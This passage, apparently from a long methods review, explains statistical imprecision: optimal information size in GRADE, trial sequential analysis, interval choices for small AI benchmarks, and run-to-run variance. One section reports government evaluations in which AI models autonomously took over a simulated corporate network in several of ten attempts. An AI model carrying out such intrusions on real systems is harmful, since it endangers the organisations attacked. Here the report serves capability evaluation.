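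The article prints β as 0.02 for this calculation, which must be a slip, because the usual 0.20 gives an OIS of about 5,980, reasonably close to the published figure, while 0.02 gives about 12,270. The review has far less data than either OIS requires.

### When raters use the OIS today

Raters now turn to the OIS only when an implausibly large effect has an interval clear of the threshold. For yes-or-no outcomes, Guyatt and colleagues count a relative reduction of more than 40% as implausibly large in *Core GRADE 2*, and possibly one of more than 30%. Raters then proceed as follows:

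| Type of outcome | Finding | Levels down |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Upper end of the interval is at least 3 times the lower end (relative risk), or 2.5 times (odds ratio) | Consider two |
| Yes or no | Ratio is smaller, but the sample is below the OIS | One |
| Yes or no | Ratio is smaller and the sample meets the OIS | None |
| Continuous, such as a pain score | Sample is under 30% of the OIS | Consider two |
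| Continuous | Sample is larger than that, but still below the OIS | One |
| Continuous | Sample meets the OIS, or 800 participants | None |

In 2011, Guyatt and colleagues said only that rating down the evidence in the neutropenia review might be warranted. Under these rules, raters who use the null as the threshold would now consider lowering the certainty by two levels, because the upper end of the review's interval is 3.3 times the lower end (0.69/0.21).

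The restriction to large effects makes sense because the confidence interval around a moderate effect cannot exclude the null when the sample is tiny. In the example with a 20% control rate, an observed reduction of 25% needs about 900 patients for its interval to exclude the null, which is half the OIS. An observed reduction of 40% needs about 330, less than a fifth of the OIS. But the restriction makes the rules more lenient for moderate effects. A review with a 25% reduction and 1,200 patients would have been rated down one level under the 2011 rules, but now keeps its rating if the threshold is the null.

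Zeng and colleagues took the cut-offs of 3 and 2.5 from simulations of network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once. Simulated samples with ratios above these values were always very far below the OIS, so raters can skip calculating it. The formula gives a similar result. With event rates of 20% and 15%, a sample that exactly meets the OIS has a ratio of about 1.5, and the ratio reaches 3 only when the sample falls to about 250 patients, a seventh of the OIS.

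### Continuous outcomes and the figure of 800

For a continuous outcome, raters choose the smallest difference they would not want to miss, Δ, and take a standard deviation (SD) from one of the studies:

n per group = 2 × (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (SD/Δ)²

When they lack a reliable MID or standard deviation, they can assume a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The formula then gives 2 × 7.84 × 25, or 392 per group, which GRADE rounds to 400 per group and 800 in total.

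In 2011 Guyatt and colleagues gave the total for the same assumption as about 400, or 200 per group, which is half of what the formula requires. A trial of that size would have only about a 52% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, not the 80% they specified. They thought their figure might give false reassurance, and advised only that raters should certainly consider rating down when the total was below it. Zeng and colleagues used 800 in 2022.

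The old figure is still one possible cut-off for rating down two levels. Zeng and colleagues call the choice of cut-off arbitrary and let raters set it between 30% and 50% of the OIS (240 to 400 participants). *Core GRADE 2* uses 30%.

### Rare events in large samples

When events are rare, the formula can require more patients than anyone will ever enrol. A meta-analysis of beta-blockers in non-cardiac surgery found a doubling of strokes (relative risk 2.22, confidence interval 1.39 to 3.56). It had 10,889 patients but only 75 strokes. At a stroke rate of about 1%, the optimal information size was 43,586 patients.

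Guyatt and colleagues nevertheless advised against rating down in 2011. They argued that randomisation had very probably balanced the groups, which had more than 5,000 patients each, so the increase in strokes was likely to be real. They suggested, based on what they called preliminary information, that 4,000 patients in total are enough when the baseline risk is below 5%. The 2022 guidance contains no such number, only advice to raters to be more restrained when the baseline risk is very low.

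The exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the method. Guyatt and colleagues say that statistical power depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients, and 75 events are few regardless of how many patients were studied. Large groups make it less likely that one group was sicker by chance, but the size of the increase in strokes remains very uncertain. The exception is therefore easier to defend when the claim is only that beta-blockers cause some strokes, not how many.

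### Choosing the effect to assume

Two raters can reach different verdicts on the same data by assuming different effects. A review of steroids for flare-ups of chronic lung disease had 602 patients and found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.42 days, with an interval from 0.65 to 2.2. Guyatt and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of one day would take 364, 636 or 754 patients, depending on which study supplied the standard deviation. The review had enough patients for only the first of these totals. With any of the three standard deviations, it had too few to detect a difference of half a day but easily enough to detect a day and a half. Under today's rules, raters with an MID of one day would rate down at the first step, because the interval includes one day.

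The accepted error rate can be just as decisive. A review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids included 1,102 patients and narrowly missed its OIS of 1,194, which it calculated with α set at 0.01. With the usual α of 0.05 and the same other assumptions, the OIS is about 770, which the review easily exceeds.

*Core GRADE 2* recommends assuming a modest relative reduction, typically 20% or 25%, whatever the studies found. If raters used the observed effect instead, a suspiciously large effect would reduce the sample size required to trust it. With the 62% reduction from the neutropenia review, for example, the OIS falls to about 770 and the 1,022 patients become sufficient.

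### Trial sequential analysis

Trial sequential analysis uses a similar sample-size calculation but applies it to every pooled result. Reviewers who update a meta-analysis after each new trial are testing the same hypothesis repeatedly, and each test is another chance of a false positive. Committees that monitor a single trial have the same problem, so they use stricter limits for early analyses. Pogue and Yusuf adapted those limits, called monitoring boundaries, to meta-analysis.

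The reviewer adds the trials in order of publication and, after each one, calculates a Z-value (the pooled effect divided by its standard error). Conventionally, a Z-value beyond 1.96 is significant. Under trial sequential analysis, the threshold starts much higher and falls as the data approach the required information size. For four equally spaced analyses, the common O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds are about 4.3, 3.0, 2.4 and 2.0. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* illustrates how this prevents reviewers from announcing an early effect that disappears once the sample is large enough.

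The required information size is usually larger than the OIS because it allows for disagreement between trials. Reviewers divide the ordinary sample size by 1 − D², where D² is the share of the pooled estimate's variance that comes from differences between trials. If D² is 50%, the required size doubles. A rater who judges imprecision by the adjusted size therefore risks counting inconsistency twice, which is also a risk with random-effects intervals.

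Whether a review has enough data also depends on which studies it includes. *Drug‐Coated Balloons Versus Other Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Strategies*, a review of treatments for narrowed heart arteries, had the 8,699 patients it needed when it included all studies. With randomised trials alone, it needed 15,238 and was about 10,000 short.

The boundaries also don't protect against biased trials. Fifteen early magnesium trials had appeared before ISIS-4, and together they crossed the boundary for a benefit that ISIS-4 then failed to find. When only ten of them are pooled and tested in this way, the result is, correctly, inconclusive.

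Castellini, Bruschettini and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing imprecision in Cochrane systematic reviews*, compared trial sequential analysis with GRADE on 100 Cochrane reviews from late 2016 and early 2017. From each review, they examined one yes-or-no outcome that pooled at least two randomised trials. They noted whether the original reviewers had rated down for imprecision, rated the outcome again under the GRADE handbook of the time, and ran a trial sequential analysis of the same trials. Only 12 reviews stated an expected effect, so the team assumed a relative reduction of 25% for the other 88.

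The original reviewers had rated down 48 of the 100 outcomes for imprecision. The team rated down 64 using the handbook and 69 using trial sequential analysis. With trial sequential analysis, they rated down 25 of the 52 outcomes that the reviewers had not. Only 13 reviews explained their criteria for imprecision, so it is hard to tell whether the other reviewers misapplied the rules or had reasons to be lenient. Only 17 of the meta-analyses reached the required information size.

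Castellini and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between the handbook ratings and trial sequential analysis, but only 0.43 between the original reviewers' ratings and either of the other two. The choice of effect again changed the results, with trial sequential analysis rating down 60 outcomes when the team assumed a 30% reduction throughout and 73 when they assumed 20%.

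The higher kappa is weak evidence that either method is right. Both methods used the same error rates and assumed effects, and the handbook at that time still made the OIS the first test for systematic reviews, so they were bound to agree often. One author works at the Copenhagen Trial Unit, which produces the software for trial sequential analysis. GRADE now reserves the OIS for implausibly large effects, so the two methods would probably disagree more often today.

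## Confidence intervals for evaluations with few items

GRADE raters usually take a confidence interval from a published analysis and judge whether it is narrow enough. AI evaluators often have to calculate the interval themselves, and the usual formula tends to give too narrow an interval for a test with ten or fifty items. A decision threshold can then fall outside the calculated interval even though a correct interval would include it.

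### The test itself, or what it stands for

Before choosing a formula, evaluators have to decide whether the interval is for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed items) or generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of similar items). The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two need different methods.

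Benchmark accuracy is easier to pin down because one source of chance disappears. If x_i is again the average that the model would get on item *i* over endless attempts, and the model makes one attempt per item, the variance of the score has two parts:

s(1 − s)/n = [average of x_i(1 − x_i)]/n + [variance of x_i]/n

The average of x_i(1 − x_i) reflects randomness in single attempts. The variance of x_i reflects how much the items differ in difficulty for this model, and it matters only if the items are treated as a sample from a larger population. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 items and a 30% chance of solving each of another 50. Its expected score is 60%, with a standard error of 3.9 points for these 100 items and 4.9 points for the population. If it always solved 60 of the items and never solved the other 40, it would score 60% every time, but the standard error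 for the population would still be 4.9 points.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows the difference on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions. The textbook interval was valid for generalized accuracy but much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Tests also differ in how much of the chance variation comes from a model's repeated answers to the same question and how much comes from differences between questions. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on the logic problems, but their results varied more between questions.

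The fixed test is the right target when only its items matter, for instance when a developer checks whether an update has broken anything in a standard suite. It also requires fewer assumptions. People write or select most test items, so the population those items supposedly come from may be hard to describe. For a buyer or regulator, though, the right target is usually the population. The rest of this section uses the population unless otherwise stated.

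Some evaluators state clearly what their confidence intervals cover. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, drew 15 programming tasks per language at random from a larger pool, and explains that its intervals account for the chance that a different set could have been drawn. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) gave models a single scenario 30 times under each condition, and warns that its intervals do not support conclusions about other scenarios. Even "sample size" is ambiguous for a test with 3 topics, 150 questions and 10 answers per question, an example Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave in a comment reprinted in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025).

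### Where the textbook interval breaks down

The textbook interval, which Anthropic recommends, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 19 correct answers out of 20, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/20), or 4.9 points, and the interval runs from 85% to 105%. The upper end also exceeds 100% for scores of 17 and 18 out of 20. For 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never makes a mistake. A score of zero also produces an interval with no width.

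These impossible values reflect a more general fault. The formula estimates the standard error from the observed score, so a lucky score near 100% also makes the result look more certain. A model with a true success rate of 90% will get all of 20 items right 12% of the time, and each time the interval will exclude the true rate. The scores whose intervals contain 90% have a total probability of about 88%, so the coverage is below the intended 95%.

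The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also produces an interval with no width when every observed result is a success. The evaluator draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their scores as the interval. Since the new samples contain only successes, they all have the same score.

### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval corrects the fault directly. For each possible true rate θ, it uses the standard error that θ would imply, and keeps θ if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

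|s − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is centred on a value slightly closer to 50% than the score is, so it stays between 0% and 100% and still has some width when the score is perfect.

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the normal distribution and uses exact binomial probabilities. With *k* successes in *n* attempts, the lower limit L is the true rate at which *k* or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit U is the rate at which *k* or fewer would:

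Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) L^j (1 − L)^(n−j) = 0.025

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n−j) = 0.025

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. L is 0% if there are no successes, and U is 100% if there are no failures. Coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, and is usually higher, so the interval is often wider than necessary.

The Bayesian beta-binomial interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which true rates are plausible before any data arrive. The usual choice treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, the updated distribution is

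θ ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1)

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Statisticians call this a credible interval. If one accepts the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, which nobody can say of a single confidence interval.

| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
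| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 99.9% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | 50% to 69% | 50% to 70% | 50% to 69% |

In the earlier example, with 20 items and a true rate of 90%, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals have about 96% coverage and the Clopper–Pearson interval has 99%. But coverage depends on the true rate and the number of items, and it can still fall short of the target. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) found that Wilson coverage dropped to 89% with 11 items and a true rate of 95%, though it was usually within 2.5 points of the target. The paper favors the Agresti–Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%. This interval applies the textbook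 formula after adding roughly two successes and two failures to the data. Choosing among these methods matters much less than avoiding the textbook interval for small tests and extreme scores.

### Simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova made the main case against the textbook interval at a machine-learning conference in 2025. They argue that benchmarks are shrinking as developers move to harder and more specialised tasks. The contract-reading test CUAD has only 510 documents, which cost an estimated $2 million to label. MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and the AIME mathematics exam has 15 problems.

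A real model's true success rate is unknown, so Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested confidence intervals on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the textbook interval relies.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate, for 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the simulation five times.

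With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, that figure would be about 87.5% with 30 items, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true value less than 95% of the time, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every sample size.

Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of true rates. If all rates are equally likely, so are all scores from 0 to n, and a fraction 2/(n + 1) of the simulated tests end with every item right or every item wrong. In those tests, the textbook interval always misses the true rate. They make up half of the tests with 3 items but only 2% of those with 100, where coverage in the remaining tests is about 94%. The textbook formula therefore causes little error for a score of 60 out of 100. But for 98 out of 100, it gives an upper limit of 4.7% on the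 failure rate, compared with 7.0% for Wilson, and that difference could matter a great deal in a safety test.

The simulation also favoured the Bayesian interval because it drew the true rates from the same distribution that the interval used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues checked the effect of this by also using true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, and rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. With few items, the mismatch between the prior and the true rates made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but their coverage generally remained at least as good as the textbook interval's.

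The textbook method also had poor coverage in small tests with clustered items and in comparisons of two models, whether or not the models answered the same items. Replacing 1.96 with a larger value from Student's t-distribution, a standard correction for small samples, improved coverage but produced some intervals more than 100 percentage points wide. Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals for the F1 score, which combines a classifier's false alarms and misses and is not a simple average. The bootstrap intervals were again too narrow, but those from a Bayesian method were not.

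For a single score, the paper recommends the Wilson or the Bayesian interval, and for more complicated designs, a Bayesian model that reflects the design. Despite the "few hundred" in its full title, the paper deliberately gives no exact number of items above which the textbook interval becomes safe, because that number depends on the case. The paper's alternatives take a few lines of code, and the slowest ran in 200 milliseconds.

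### Replies and dissent

No one seems to have published a direct reply defending the textbook interval. The main argument for it is that it usually works when its assumptions hold, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it is appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of items. It also extends easily to clustered items and paired comparisons, as Miller emphasised. The Bayesian alternatives need a separate model for each design, and those models can fail too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that a Bayesian method for paired comparisons in small samples deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

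Arawjo's own simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items support the warning against the bootstrap. His software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items, though he says his simulations only loosely informed that cut-off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also considers conventional analysis inadequate for small samples with a layered structure, and has developed a Bayesian framework, HiBayES, to analyse them.

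Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, rejects error bars for such tests. In *standard error of what now* (2025), he argues that a machine solving even one of the 15 AIME problems is interesting in itself, and for so small a test he advises, "Just look at the answers!" In a later post, *metascience of pull requests* (2025), he objects more generally to frequentist claims about performance beyond the sample. He was responding to Jessica Hullman, who had asked in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) why others dismissed calls for more reporting of uncertainty as "a weird obsession with statistics".

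Recht is right about claims that something is possible. One correct proof shows that a model can produce such a proof, and a confidence interval does not make this more certain. Reading the answers may also reveal a faulty question or a lucky guess. But if a model solved 12 of 15 problems, a buyer cannot tell from the answers alone whether it will solve 60% or 90% of the next hundred. Estimating that requires some method of generalising from a sample.

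### Ten attempts at a network attack

AISI's reports on autonomous hacking include both kinds of claim. Taking over its simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

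The first completion showed that the model could do the task, but its success rate is much less certain. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate is about 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one.

Fisher's exact test asks how surprising the gap would be if the two checkpoints were equally good. It takes the 9 successes in 20 attempts as given and considers every way of dividing them between two groups of ten. A division at least as uneven as 3 and 6 has a probability of

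p = 2 × (25,200 + 5,400 + 450 + 10)/167,960 ≈ 0.37

where 167,960 is the number of ways to choose 9 attempts out of 20, and the terms in brackets count the choices that give the older checkpoint 3, 2, 1 or 0 successes. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap this large more than a third of the time.

The data suggest that the newer checkpoint is better but do not establish it, and the p-value of 0.37 does not show that the two are equally good. The observed difference is 30 percentage points, with an interval from −12 to +60 by Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals. The Bayesian probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate is 90% with uniform priors. A study would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, according to the sample-size formula used for the optimal information size. Those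 attempts could use 4 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per checkpoint at AISI's limit of 100 million per attempt.

GPT-5.5 and the older checkpoint of Mythos Preview both succeeded 3 times. Newcombe's interval for the difference in their success rates runs from −36 to +36 percentage points, so their equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability.

AISI has other evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had failed to complete it. The number of steps a model completed is also more informative than whether it succeeded. The older checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April. But evaluators can't treat ten attempts at 32 steps as 320 independent items, because a model that gets stuck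 at one step may never reach the later ones.

All these intervals describe repeated attempts at one particular network, which is a fixed test with a single item. More attempts would not make them apply to corporate networks in general. AISI had only two such cyber ranges. Neither had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

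### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often end without a single failure. The result is reassuring, but it leaves a range of failure rates possible. If a model fails with probability θ on each run, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − θ)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the data do not rule out at 95% confidence:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians know the approximation as the rule of three. Fifty clean runs leave a failure rate of about 6% possible, and evaluators need about 300 to bring the bound down to 1%:

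| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An evaluator who sees one failure needs about 473 runs to support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, compared with 300 if there are no failures. A system that meets this bound could still fail 10,000 times in a million uses.

Published bounds for the same data can differ slightly. The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, whereas an ordinary 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice that loses sight of the user's goal, reports a Wilson upper limit of 5.6% for no failures in 65 responses, while the one-sided exact bound is 4.5%.

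The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, have the same probability of failure, and represent the situations the claim covers. Running one prompt 300 times without a failure may support a bound of 1% for that prompt, but not for others. If an evaluator runs 10 scenarios 30 times each without a failure, and the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the 300 runs contain only 10 independent observations and the bound is 26%.

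In practice the dependence is usually partial, but it can still be strong. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in strategic games, ran repeated trials with the same prompt, game and history of play. Resampling whole groups of trials, instead of treating each trial as independent, made the intervals for individual models 4.1 times as wide at the median. Since interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, this is roughly equivalent to having one seventeenth as many independent trials.

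## Differences between repeated runs of the same model

Running the same test twice on the same model usually gives two different scores. A run here means one pass through the whole test, so K runs give K attempts at each item. More runs reduce the random error from this variation, but not the random error from having few items.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

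Many tests also give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and let it work as an agent over many steps. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists external services as a source of randomness alongside the sampling of words. A search engine may return different pages on different days, or a slow server may make an attempt exceed its time limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that pass rates seem to change with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though Anthropic had not measured the effect formally.

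If a second model grades the answers, its grades can vary too, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* names such graders as a significant source of uncertainty. If a grader accepts a borderline answer nine times in ten, the score for that item has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 between runs, even if the model writes the same answer every time. A grader that is always too lenient doesn't cause this variation, so repeated runs will not reveal the leniency.

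Some differences in score come from deliberate changes to the test setup, not from variation between identical runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on mathematics tests moved by up to 15 points as the temperature varied between 0 and 1, and that models trained to follow instructions did worse without their usual prompt format. On a 30-problem test, one model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, although three runs with each program are too few to rule out chance. Averaging over more runs measures such differences more precisely but does not remove them, because they reflect how the model performs under different conditions.

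### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

A model can give different answers on repeated runs even at temperature zero, where the answers should in theory be identical. This happens because computers round numbers, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adds 1, the result rounds up to 1.0078, but if it adds each small number to 1 in turn, the result rounds down to 1 each time.

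This example comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* explains how such tiny errors change a model's answer. The order of the additions depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size, the number of requests the system handles together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, as in one case where "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, a rounding error can reverse their ranking. Once the software picks a different token, everything after it can differ.

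Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 set-ups, combining two types of processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. With 16-bit numbers (BF16), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 points on AIME'24, which combines that year's two 15-problem AIME exams, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to 0 on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points for the same model on AIME'24 with ordinary random sampling, so temperature zero did not make results more consistent when the hardware changed.

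Customers of a commercial model cannot control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the service. In a September 2025 post on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog (quoted in Willison 2025), Horace He and others called this varying load the primary reason nearly all such services give inconsistent output. They also published code that made the output of one model, Qwen3-8B, fully repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that such fixes have a drawback. It also cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by more than ten percent between repeats of the same tests.

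When a model works as an agent, a small difference between runs can decide whether it succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two temperature-zero runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, and then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

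### How runs and items combine

Miller gives the variance of a score when a model makes K attempts at each of n items:

variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

B is the variance between items (differences in difficulty), and W is the average variance within items (chance differences between attempts at the same item). More runs reduce only W/K, while more items reduce the contributions of both B and W. If only performance on this fixed set of items matters, B drops out and the variance is W/(nK).

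Take a test with 30 items, a mean score of 60%, B = 0.15 and W = 0.09:

| Runs (K) | Standard error for similar items in general | Standard error for these 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 2 | 8.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 7.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 16 | 7.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 64 | 7.1 points | 0.7 points |

Sixteen runs make the score on these 30 items four times as precise as a single run would. They only slightly improve the estimate of how the model would do on other problems, because the standard error of that estimate can't fall below √(0.15/30), or 7.1 points, without more items. Spreading the same 480 attempts over more items would reduce it much further, to 3.8 points with 120 items and 4 runs, or 2.2 points with 480 items and a single run.

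Evaluators also get that last figure if they wrongly treat 16 attempts at each of 30 items as 480 independent results. Miller warns against this and advises averaging the attempts at each item, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

More runs can therefore replace more items when the claim concerns only the fixed test, and can partly replace them when W is large compared with B. If a model has the same chance of success on every item, B is zero and an extra run reduces the variance as much as adding an equal number of new items. A second run adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer to a given item, because W is then zero. Miller suggests increasing K until W/K is well below B. In his example, item success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. Two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of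 runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Real models seem to have a somewhat less favourable split. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that item success rates roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's average score. That distribution implies that B and W are equal, each p(1 − p)/2, so even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error by only 29%. Wang also found that better models tend to solve an item either nearly always or nearly never, which leaves less luck for extra runs to average out. (The picture changes when two models answer the same items, because much of the difference between items then cancels.)

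Evaluators can estimate W from as few as two runs if they keep the result for each item. For an item that a model solved c times in K runs, the estimate is c(K − c)/(K(K − 1)), and W is the average over all items. B is then the variance of the item averages minus W/K. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which is B/(B + W). In the 30-item example it is 0.63, so differences between items account for about 63% of the variance in single attempts.

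Taking the standard deviation of a few overall scores is a much less reliable way to estimate variation between runs than using item-level results. In Wang's example, with 100 items, five runs and a 50% chance of success on every item, the variance estimated from overall scores is typically off by about 70%, compared with 3% for the item-level estimate.

Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for more runs, because it can move variance from W to B. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature zero, it would always get the items above 50% right and the others wrong. W would fall from 1/6 to zero, but B would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, as Miller shows. The total variance for a single run would stay the same, and extra runs could no longer reduce it. Wang saw this pattern in results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about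 code. Most of the variance was in W at a temperature of 0.8 and in B at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

### Reasoning models on small mathematics tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on the 30-problem AIME'24, the 40-problem AMC'23 and MATH500, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. One more correct answer on AIME'24 raises the score by 3.3 points. They reported standard deviations between runs of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure is implausible because, if a model attempts 30 problems independently, the true standard deviation of its score cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points.

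The article's detailed results are more modest. For ten models with 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation ranged from 3.3 to 7.7 points over ten runs on AIME'24, and from 0.1 to 1.9 points over three runs on MATH500. The smallest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a single run could have produced 20% or 37%.

This variation is enough to make a model look improved when it is not. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over that DeepSeek model on several tests. Over ten runs, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, not significantly better than the DeepSeek model's 28.7%.

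Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. For the DeepSeek model, ten runs reduce the standard error on these 30 problems to 1.5 points. But according to the formula, the standard error for similar problems in general is still about 6.9 points, compared with 8.3 for a single run.

They also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different hardware. Average AIME'24 scores over several runs differed between clusters by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Hardware probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because with ten runs on each cluster and a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of the five averages.

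### Coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured variation on a larger test, the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. They also cite Shen and colleagues, who found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on the same test.

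Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in any of the six model-scaffold pairs. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, although ten runs are too few to establish a real increase.

DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Multiplying the squared standard deviation by 500 gives W ≈ 0.11, about half of the total variance of 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.23. This agrees with Wang's model. The share was smaller for other combinations of model and scaffold, such as a quarter for Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5%.

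Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs per agent are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two agents. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a true difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. The calculation includes only variation between runs on the same 500 problems, so a difference detected with this many runs may not hold on another 500.

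### Computing resources

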